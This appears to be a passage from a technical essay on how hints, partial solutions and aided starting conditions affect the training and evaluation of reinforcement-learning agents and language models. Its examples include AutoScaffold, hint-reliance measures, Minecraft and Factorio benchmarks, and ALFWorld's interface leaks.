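A designer can also give the model the beginning of a correct solution and let it finish. This is the language-model version of the reverse curricula used in games and robotics. If a model gets each half of a solution right 1% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 100 if it starts halfway.

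*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the problems describes a function f on the positive integers, and the task is to find the possible values of f(1000). The partial solution reveals that applying f twice returns the original number, and that f leaves odd numbers unchanged. Training used the first half of each solution for 100 steps, then the first quarter for 1,900. The model's average on five mathematics benchmarks, tested without hints, rose from 53.1 to 63.3. When training used half of each solution throughout, the average reached 60.3.

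Li and colleagues also tried a last stage with no partial solutions and saw no further gain. This is a little surprising, because in theory the last training environment should match the test. Perhaps a model that can finish a solution given its first quarter can usually write that quarter too, whereas learning to shear sheep doesn't teach an agent how to smelt iron.

Two newer methods set the amount of help more carefully. Qu and colleagues look for the shortest opening that lets the untrained model succeed at least once, and train on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length throughout training to keep the average success rate near 50%, and gives somewhat more help on harder problems. Without this adjustment, an opening that starts at the right length soon becomes too long as the model improves. In the last fifth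 of training, Beliaev's method shrinks all the openings to nothing.

With the same amount of computation, Beliaev's method was 2.1 times as accurate as ordinary GRPO on unseen problems for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.6 times as accurate for one with 1.7 billion. Part of the gain comes from shorter attempts, because a model that starts partway through a solution can go through the data about twice. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to measure each problem's difficulty beforehand. The gain was largest for the smallest model, so larger models may benefit less.

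*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes the openings from a model's earlier correct attempts instead of a textbook solution. For problems that the model nearly always solves, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the model partway through a wrong answer, which lowers the success rate towards 50%.

### A teacher that writes and tests the aids

In all these methods, people decide what form the help takes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, gave that job to a language model. The teacher is GPT-5.5, and its students have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. It writes general advice for a whole class of tasks, and in mathematics it also sets how much of each reference solution the student sees. Every 10 training steps it revises the aids:

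1. It looks up the student's success rates, reads a selection of attempts and reviews its own earlier decisions, with up to 15 queries.
2. It diagnoses the failures in each class, proposes new advice and decides how often the student should see it.
3. The student tries a set of held-out tasks with no advice, with the current advice and with the proposed advice.
4. The teacher compares the results, then adopts the new advice, keeps the old, combines them or drops both.

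The advice appears in at most half of the groups in each class, so the student always gets some practice without it.

A log from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, shows one of these revisions. In the failed heating tasks that the teacher read, the student kept trying the coffee machine and the stove, though only the microwave works. In tasks with two objects, it placed only one or invented a command to move both at once. In tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, it never switched the lamp on. The teacher wrote advice for each problem and tested it:

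| Task | No advice | Current advice | Proposed advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object | 6.7% | 30.0% | 40.0% | Adopted |
| Examine under a lamp | 26.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | Adopted |
| Place two objects | 13.3% | None existed | 10.0% | Dropped |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so the new heating advice was ahead by three games and the two-object advice was behind by one. A test this small can detect seriously harmful advice but cannot reliably rank two similar versions.

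By the next revision, the student's success rate on heating tasks without advice had risen from 6.2% to 16.7%. Its success rate on cleaning tasks, where the advice had not changed, rose even more, from 21.6% to 47.4%, so ordinary training probably accounts for some of the improvement in heating.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to four kinds of task. All the scores below are from tests without aids.

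| Task | Trained without aids | Trained with AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Mathematics, 4-billion-parameter student | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, 1.5-billion-parameter student | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct graphics-processor code, easy tasks | 59% | 63% |
| Correct graphics-processor code, medium tasks | 50% | 54% |
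| Correct graphics-processor code, hard tasks | 32% | 33% |

The baselines for the first four rows come from earlier papers, so small differences in set-up may affect the gaps. The 7.2-point gain on household tasks also compares two kinds of average, because AutoScaffold's 93.9% weights the six task types equally and the baseline's 86.7% does not. With equal weights, the baseline would score 84.6% and the gain would be 9.4 points (calculated before rounding).

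In mathematics, the stronger teacher mainly makes training faster and more convenient. The 4-billion-parameter student did about as well with the teacher as with self-hinting, which scored 70.0% without one. The 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 62.4% in 350 steps, while Li and colleagues' method reached 61.1% in 1,100 steps and 63.3% in 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and measured success on the household tasks, again without aids:

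| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.9% |
| Revision every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Revision every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| No aids at all | 86.7% |
| Advice in every group | 86.0% |
| Teacher sees only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| No testing of proposed advice | 79.8% |
| Fixed advice from another project | 78.6% |

Poorly chosen help led to worse results than no help. Without the tests, bad advice can stay in the prompts of a whole class for 10 training steps. The low score for fixed advice is harder to interpret, because the advice was written for a different student and may have been unsuitable from the start.

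In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether revising the advice matters. They saved copies of the student at several points in training, then trained each one for 20 more steps with revised advice, with the previous advice and with no advice. The revised advice gave the best results every time.

### When an aid is too strong

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when general advice makes training more informative. Let s be the success rate in a class of tasks without the advice and σ the rate with it. As their measure of the learning signal, they use the average variance of the rewards within a group. If the advice helps every task in the class equally, it changes this variance by

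[(G − 1)/G] × (σ − s)(1 − σ − s).

Advice increases the variance only if σ, the success rate with advice, lies between s, the rate without it, and 1 − s. For a class with a 20% success rate and groups of eight, the variance without advice is at most 0.14. Advice that raises success to 50% increases the variance by 0.08. Advice that raises success to 80% leaves it unchanged, and advice that raises success to 90% lowers it by 0.06, even though the student now succeeds on most attempts. Once the success rate without advice is above 50%, advice that raises the rate reduces the signal. The teacher is therefore instructed to start withdrawing advice at that point.

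The teacher handled partial solutions in a similar way. In one block of mathematics training, the student gave only wrong answers to 575 of 2,560 problems and only right answers to 156. The teacher revealed more of the solution for problems the student always failed, up to a limit of half, and less for those it always solved. For 117 problems, the teacher increased the share revealed from a quarter to a half, and the student then answered 86 of them correctly at least once.

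On average, the share of the solution shown to the student rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7% by the end. So the teacher withdrew help from some problems, but the student still started most of its practice partway through a solution.

This analysis covers only how much the student can learn while it has the aid. Zhang and colleagues point out that, taken alone, it would favour showing useful advice in every group, but in their experiment doing so left the student slightly worse than giving it no advice.

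### Whether models come to rely on hints

Constant help seems to waste training more than it damages the model. The household student that received advice in every group scored 86.0%, while one that never received any scored 86.7%. The mathematics model that always started from half a solution scored 60.3%, almost the same as the 60.4% that Zhang and colleagues list for 2,000 steps of training without hints. Both models that received constant help still scored far higher than they did before training. By contrast, the performance of agents trained with action masks collapsed when the masks were removed.

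*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports a similar gap. A model trained with gradually withdrawn hints averaged 62.6 when tested without hints, and a model trained with fixed hints averaged 60.8. The paper presents this as evidence against dependence, but the result would be the same if the second model had become somewhat dependent on its hints.

Qu and colleagues found clearer evidence of dependence by changing one instruction. Normally, their model could go back over the partial solution in its prompt. In a second version, they told it to continue from the next step without repeating or rephrasing anything. The model then solved more problems with the partial solution and fewer without it. Their explanation is that a model that reworks the given steps also practises from points it could have reached by itself. When it later starts without a partial solution, it only has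 to reach one of those points.

A designer can estimate this risk before the hint is gone. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, compare how likely the model is to write a correct answer with the hint and without it. They define hint reliance, ρ_c, as the average of

log P(answer | problem and hint) − log P(answer | problem)

over the correct answers that the model writes with the hint. If p_h is the success rate with the hint, the success rate without it is at least

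p_h × exp(−ρ_c).

If a model succeeds 50% of the time with a hint and the reliance is 2.3, it must succeed at least 5% of the time without the hint. If the reliance is 6.9, that minimum falls to 0.05%. Suggesting that the model try factoring an expression should produce low reliance, because the model might have thought of it anyway. Giving the model the factors should produce high reliance, because this does the key step for it.

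Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints. When they rewarded it only for producing groups with mixed results, reliance rose steadily. When they also penalised reliance, the hints became shorter and more general, and the student did better without them:

| Student | No hints in training | Hints, no penalty | Hints, reliance penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
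| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

In practice they divide reliance by the length of the answer, so the guarantee does not apply directly to the quantity they penalise. The penalty also does not stop every leak. For example, one hint gives the length of a diagonal as "just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25.

Testing a model without hints does not show how it will respond to a bad one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was always given full worked reasoning during training. In one test, the prompt contained shuffled reasoning and told the model it could use the reasoning if helpful. The score dropped to 20.4, apparently because the model followed the reasoning instead of solving the problem itself, much as the sphere-collecting agent followed a bot that led it to the wrong spheres. The paper's own method gives hints only after the model has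 failed without them, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the model to produce those answers from the problem alone.

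## Judging what a score from an aided start shows

A success rate from an aided start measures only the steps the agent still has to do itself. Suppose an agent gets wool in 90% of episodes when it starts with shears, but makes shears in only 10% of episodes when it starts with nothing. If it uses shears it made as well as it uses supplied ones, it gets wool in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of episodes when it starts with nothing. Both scores are accurate, but the 9% can't be calculated from the 90% without knowing how often the agent makes shears.

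The 9% is only an estimate. An agent that has spent most of the episode making shears has less time to find a sheep, which would lower the score. But an agent can also get wool without shears by killing a sheep, and that would raise the score. The designer therefore has to run the test from the bare start instead of relying on the multiplication.

### The four-cell test

Testing the agent from both starts shows how much worse it does without the aid, but not whether training with the aid is to blame. For that, the designer needs a second group of agents that trained for equally long without the aid, and has to test both groups both ways. With invented numbers, the results might be:

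| | Tested with shears | Tested from the bare start |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with shears | 90% | 9% |
| Trained without shears | 20% | 2% |

From the bare start, the agents that trained with shears succeed 9% of the time and the others 2%. What the first group learned with the aid therefore carried over to the full task, an effect called transfer. Both groups succeed a tenth as often without shears, so the first group's drop from 90% to 9% reflects a harder start rather than severe dependence on the aid. Ratios are more informative than percentage points here because an agent has to make the tool and then use it, so its overall success rate is the product of the success rates for the two steps.

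Suppose the agents trained without shears had scored 70% with them and 50% from the bare start. Their success would fall by less than a third, compared with a tenfold fall for the agents trained with shears. This would show that training with shears had made those agents dependent on them.

The Snake experiments trained agents with and without a safety filter, then tested both groups with the filter on and off. Turning the filter off reduced wins by 23% for agents trained with the strict filter and no penalty, but by only 5% for agents trained without a filter.

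The designer also has to record how far the agent gets from the bare start, because the four cells do not show which step fails. In the example, the agent makes shears in 10% of episodes and gets wool in 90% of those, so it lacks only the ability to make shears. If it made shears in 60% of episodes and still got wool in only 9% of all episodes, it would be failing in 85% of the episodes in which it had shears. Perhaps it always had them in its hand during training and never learned to equip them.

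| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agents trained with the aid do better from the bare start than the others | Transfer |
| They lose a much larger share of their success than the others when the aid is gone | Dependence |
| They fail at the steps the aid skipped, but do well once past them | A missing skill |
| Neither group succeeds from the bare start | The aided score covers one part of a task that neither group can do |

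These results can occur together. The agent in the first example shows both transfer and a missing skill.

Comparing agents that rarely succeed takes many test episodes. To have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 9% from one of 6%, a designer needs about 1,200 episodes per agent. In 100 episodes from the bare start, the agent would make its own shears in only about ten. The designer can save the game each time the agent makes shears, then restart from each save several times to see how well the agent uses them.

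### Aids built into Minecraft benchmarks

The benchmark's designers often choose the aids. MineRL, a software package for training agents in Minecraft, includes tasks with very different starts. Its BASALT tasks, in which people, rather than a reward function, judge the results, also differ greatly in the items the agent starts with.

| Task | What the agent has at the start | What the task does not test |
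|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A compass that points near a goal 64 metres away | Searching without a direction |
| Treechop | An iron axe, in a forest | Finding trees and making an axe |
| Obtain a diamond | No items | |
| Find a cave (BASALT) | No items | |
| Make a waterfall (BASALT) | A water bucket, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel and 20 cobblestones | Making a bucket and finding water |
| Build an animal pen (BASALT) | 64 fences, 64 gates, a carrot, wheat and seeds, in a village | Making fences and finding a village |
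| Build a village house (BASALT) | 30 kinds of item, 28 of them in stacks of 64 | Gathering materials |

In the navigation task, the compass points to a place a small random distance from the goal, so the agent still has to find the goal by sight once it is close. The house-building inventory also helps less than it seems to. The house has to match the style of the village, and most of the 30 kinds of item are wrong for any given village, so the agent has to choose among them.

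*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* describes seven environments. In the primary one, agents start with an empty inventory and must obtain a diamond. Entrants can train on tasks that supply an axe or a compass, but the organisers evaluate agents only on the diamond task. An aid can therefore raise the final score only through what the agent learned while training with it.

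An agent can start with an empty inventory and still play a modified game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, present the third version of Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. As far as they know, no earlier algorithm had found Minecraft diamonds "from scratch", meaning without examples of human play or a planned sequence of training tasks. The agent starts with nothing, but according to the earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it played with MineRL's block-breaking speed multiplied by 100, a setting taken from the Minecraft study of Kanitscheider and colleagues.

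The change was made because breaking a block can require holding down a key for hundreds of steps, and a policy that picks its actions partly at random keeps letting go. If a block takes 100 steps to break and the policy has a 95% chance of attacking on each step, it succeeds on only 0.6% of tries. At 100 times the speed, the block breaks in one step, so the policy succeeds on 95% of tries.

Dreamer's environment also differed from the original in smaller ways. It kept the jump key pressed long enough for a jump to happen. It also no longer ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, because the episode had often ended before the agent could pick up the diamond. These two changes mostly repair faults in the software. The diamonds Dreamer collected show that it can discover a long chain of tools and materials without human examples. They don't show whether it could mine at normal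 speed, because faster block breaking removes a skill that a human player needs.

### Why different starts need separate rankings

Suppose a second agent gets wool in 60% of episodes with supplied shears and makes its own shears in half of its bare-start episodes, so its bare-start score is about 30%. The first agent scores higher than the second with supplied shears, 90% to 60%, but lower without them, 9% to 30%. No fixed discount could convert aided scores into bare-start scores, because the discount depends on how good each agent is at the skipped steps.

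Minecraft results are hard to rank for the same reason. Kanitscheider and colleagues let agents keep their inventories in half of all episodes, while Dreamer always started with nothing. The agents in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) first learned from recordings of human play, and their goal was a diamond pickaxe, which requires more than finding one diamond. Their training episodes lasted 12,000 frames, while Dreamer's could last 36,000 steps.

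The same behaviour can produce very different scores depending on how it is rewarded. MineRL's reward for the diamond task rises from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, for a total of 1,571. Dreamer's version gives 1 for each of the same 12 items. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond earns 35% of the maximum on the first scale and 92% on the second. Results also depend on what is counted. Every Dreamer agent found at least one diamond during training, but by the end of training the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

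Samvelyan and colleagues give rules for fair comparisons in MiniHack. Everyone should use the same:

- set of available actions
- kinds of observation
- episode length
- reward function
- game character
- settings for anything else that could affect difficulty

The game character belongs on the list because different NetHack characters begin with different equipment. MiniHack's default character is a rogue for navigation tasks and a caveman for tasks about using items. Samvelyan and colleagues also ask researchers to disclose any extra information used in training or testing. To test whether agents can cope with new levels, researchers should train them on a limited set of levels and test them on held-out levels or on the full range.

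They recommend reporting the median of at least five training runs as the main result. One unusual run has little effect on a median, but a median can also hide failed runs. If three runs score 0.9 and two score 0, the median is 0.9. They therefore suggest publishing the learning curves too, either for every run or with a measure of the spread.

### Adding aids one at a time

A benchmark can offer the same task with and without aids while keeping everything else the same. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents that control simulated robots. In the Standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors and usually cannot reset the scene. In the Privileged setting, it can read the exact state of the simulator and reset the scene without limit. The initial scene, time limit and success rule are the same in both.

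| Agent | Privileged | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.7% | 24.1% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 10.1% |

The aids change the gaps between the agents' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 17 percentage points with the aids and by one point without them. Gemini leads Kimi by 5 points with the aids and by 14 without them. The smallest gaps mean little, because the Standard column covers 65 more tasks and each agent attempted each task only once. On the 391 tasks with both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with the aids and 30% without them.

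Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra the two main aids separately, using the Standard interface and the same 391 tasks:

| Aids added | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets, with saved states | 53% |
| Both | 68% |

Resets added 25 percentage points and exact states added 17. Together they added 40, close to the sum, so each aid mostly helped where the other did not. The remaining gap to 77% must come from other differences between the settings or from chance. With resets alone, 66% of the successes came in an episode the agent had started from a saved state. The agent was in effect making its own aided starts, which let it retry a difficult stage without repeating the earlier ones.

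Some of an aid's apparent benefit comes from trying again. Wang and colleagues looked at 91 tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed at a stage needing precision, such as a tight fit. When the model tried them again without exact object states or resets, and without being told when it had succeeded, it solved 19%. With exact object states it solved 21%, so they had almost no effect at these stages. With resets it solved 36%. Without the unaided run, a reader might have credited the exact states with the whole 21%.

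These experiments cover only half of the four-cell test. They measure how much the aids help an agent that has already been trained, but they cannot show what an agent would learn by training with them.

### Supplied parts and open play in Factorio

Some benchmarks use an aided start for one kind of task and an open-ended start for another. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, tested language models in Factorio, a game about building automated factories. The models played by writing short programs. The two kinds of test were:

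| | Lab-play | Open-play |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build a production line for a named item | Build the largest possible factory |
| Supplies | Enough parts for the task | Resources the agent finds in a new world |
| Technology | All unlocked | Unlocked through the agent's own research |
| Length | 128 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Score | Share of tasks completed | Value of all goods produced, and number of milestones |

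The two scores use different units, so people are unlikely to average them or rank them together. A lab-play task counts as complete if the factory reaches the target output in a 60-second trial after any step, even if the agent breaks the factory later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models from that time, completed 21.9% of lab-play attempts, compared with 15.1% for DeepSeek-v3 and 13.0% for Gemini 2. DeepSeek and Gemini could both build simple automated production lines when they had the parts and a target. In open-play they rarely tried to build factories, and Gemini once spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Lab-play had not tested whether they would choose a sensible goal.

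It also left out the decision to invest in research. In open-play, only Claude invested consistently. After about 3,000 steps it began to use electric mining drills, and the value of its production rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. When everything is already unlocked, an agent that would never have done any research doesn't score lower for it.

The gap does not measure the effect of the supplied parts alone, because lab-play also gives agents a goal and unlocks the technology. Hopkins and colleagues could separate these effects by giving agents the parts in open-play, or by setting a goal without supplying the parts. The conference version of *Factorio Learning Environment* has 33 lab-play tasks, up from 24 in the earlier version, so success rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

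### Help hidden in the interface

An agent can also get help from the way a benchmark presents its tasks. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found two such aids in ALFWorld, the household simulation in which AutoScaffold's students trained. Objects are placed predictably, and many agents receive a list of the currently possible actions at every step. The list reveals where things are, because it includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is in that cabinet.

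Chen and Chen wrote a script that needs very little information. It checks the places where the target object was most often found in the training games and, once it finds the object, carries out a fixed sequence of actions. It solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, in an average of 9.7 steps. The benchmark's own hand-coded expert solved 90.3%. A version of the script that used only the action list, not the room description, also solved every game. When Chen and Chen added false options to take the target at every location, that version solved 18.7%.

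They then tested language models that other researchers had trained with the action list. The best was a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8% |
| All descriptions of the room blank | 74.6% |
| False options in the action list | 83.6% |
| Blank descriptions and false options | 23.9% |
| False hint about where the target is | 64.9% |

The model managed fairly well with either source of information, but not when both were missing. Its behavior also depended little on whether its actions had worked. When an action silently failed, it repeated the action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually responded to the failure later, when the next action it would have taken was unavailable.

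Scores near 90% on ALFWorld are therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what it sees. AutoScaffold's 93.9% is lower than the script's score. This limits what the absolute score shows, but it does not invalidate the comparison between training with and without AutoScaffold.

A low score under altered conditions can also mislead. Chen and Chen point out that the models' training had not included false options or silent failures, so the models may have failed because the conditions were unfamiliar. They propose training another agent on the altered games as a control, which would supply the missing row of the four-cell test. They also suggest reporting every success rate alongside a simple script's score and a score under altered conditions.

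A benchmark can guide agents without giving them ready-made strategies. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASIWorld*, put 14 agents into a newly created survival world for seven hours. The agents all used the same general-purpose coding harness, with no web search and no prebuilt game tools, scripts or strategies. They could read the game's public guide and write their own programs. They also had a ten-course introduction to basics such as foraging and crafting, which Lin and colleagues included so that trouble with the interface would not hide differences in longer-term ability.

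Twelve of the agents completed nine or ten of the courses. Only five finished a shelter, four got past the first floor of a dungeon, and two beat a regional boss. Several agents that did well in the guided introduction achieved little afterwards. A score from the introduction would have made most of the agents look about equally capable.

Lin and colleagues did not test agents without the introduction, so its effect on later progress is unknown. They ran the seven-hour season once, and an agent that spent time building a shelter had less time for dungeons. The exact ranking of the agents could easily change in another run.

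### When an aided start is the better test

An aided start is often the right choice for testing one skill. An agent that cannot find iron will never get far enough to show whether it can arrange an oil refinery, so Factorio's lab-play supplies the parts. If every agent scores zero from the bare start, those scores can't be used to tell the agents apart.

Aided tests also take less compute. A lab-play attempt in Factorio takes at most 128 steps, about one-fortieth as many as an open-play run, so researchers can run more attempts and get a more precise success rate. In the wool example, if the agent were tested from the bare start, most of the testing time would go to episodes in which it never gets shears.

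The supplied items may also be part of the job. A company that buys a robot to shear sheep will give it shears, so the relevant success rate is the one with shears. The robot's result when starting without shears would matter only if it might lose or break them. The agent in MineRL's house-building task receives materials, much as a builder receives bricks and timber.

For office work, an empty start can be unrealistically easy. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications such as email, calendars and online shops. They argue that people rarely begin a task with an empty inbox, and that a folder containing the one necessary file is easier to use than a folder of ten files, only some of them relevant. In one task, the agent grades homework that students emailed. Some students submitted more than once, so the agent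 has to find the latest version, a step it could skip if each student had sent only one email.

About 67% of the tasks begin with files, messages or records that the designers prepared. Li and colleagues did not run the same tasks from empty or simplified starts, so the benchmark does not show how much difficulty the extra material adds. The benchmark also helps the agent by giving it only the applications each task needs, always fewer than ten of the 32, so it doesn't have to search through irrelevant tools.

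A useful test start resembles the conditions in which people will use the agent, including the clutter. A bare start is not necessarily more realistic or harder than a full one. If the conditions of use vary, the designer should test several starts and report each score separately.

### What to report about the start

A reader can judge a score much more easily if the report states:

- what the agent holds at the start, its health, what lies nearby, and how much these vary between episodes
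- any changes to the normal rules, including block-breaking speed, protection and resets
- what information and tools the agent receives, such as a compass, a list of possible actions, a guide or ready-made skills
- which aids were present in training, which were present in the test, and when the designer withdrew them
- the scores with and without each important aid, with the number of test episodes and the result of every training run
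- how well a random policy or a simple script does from the same start
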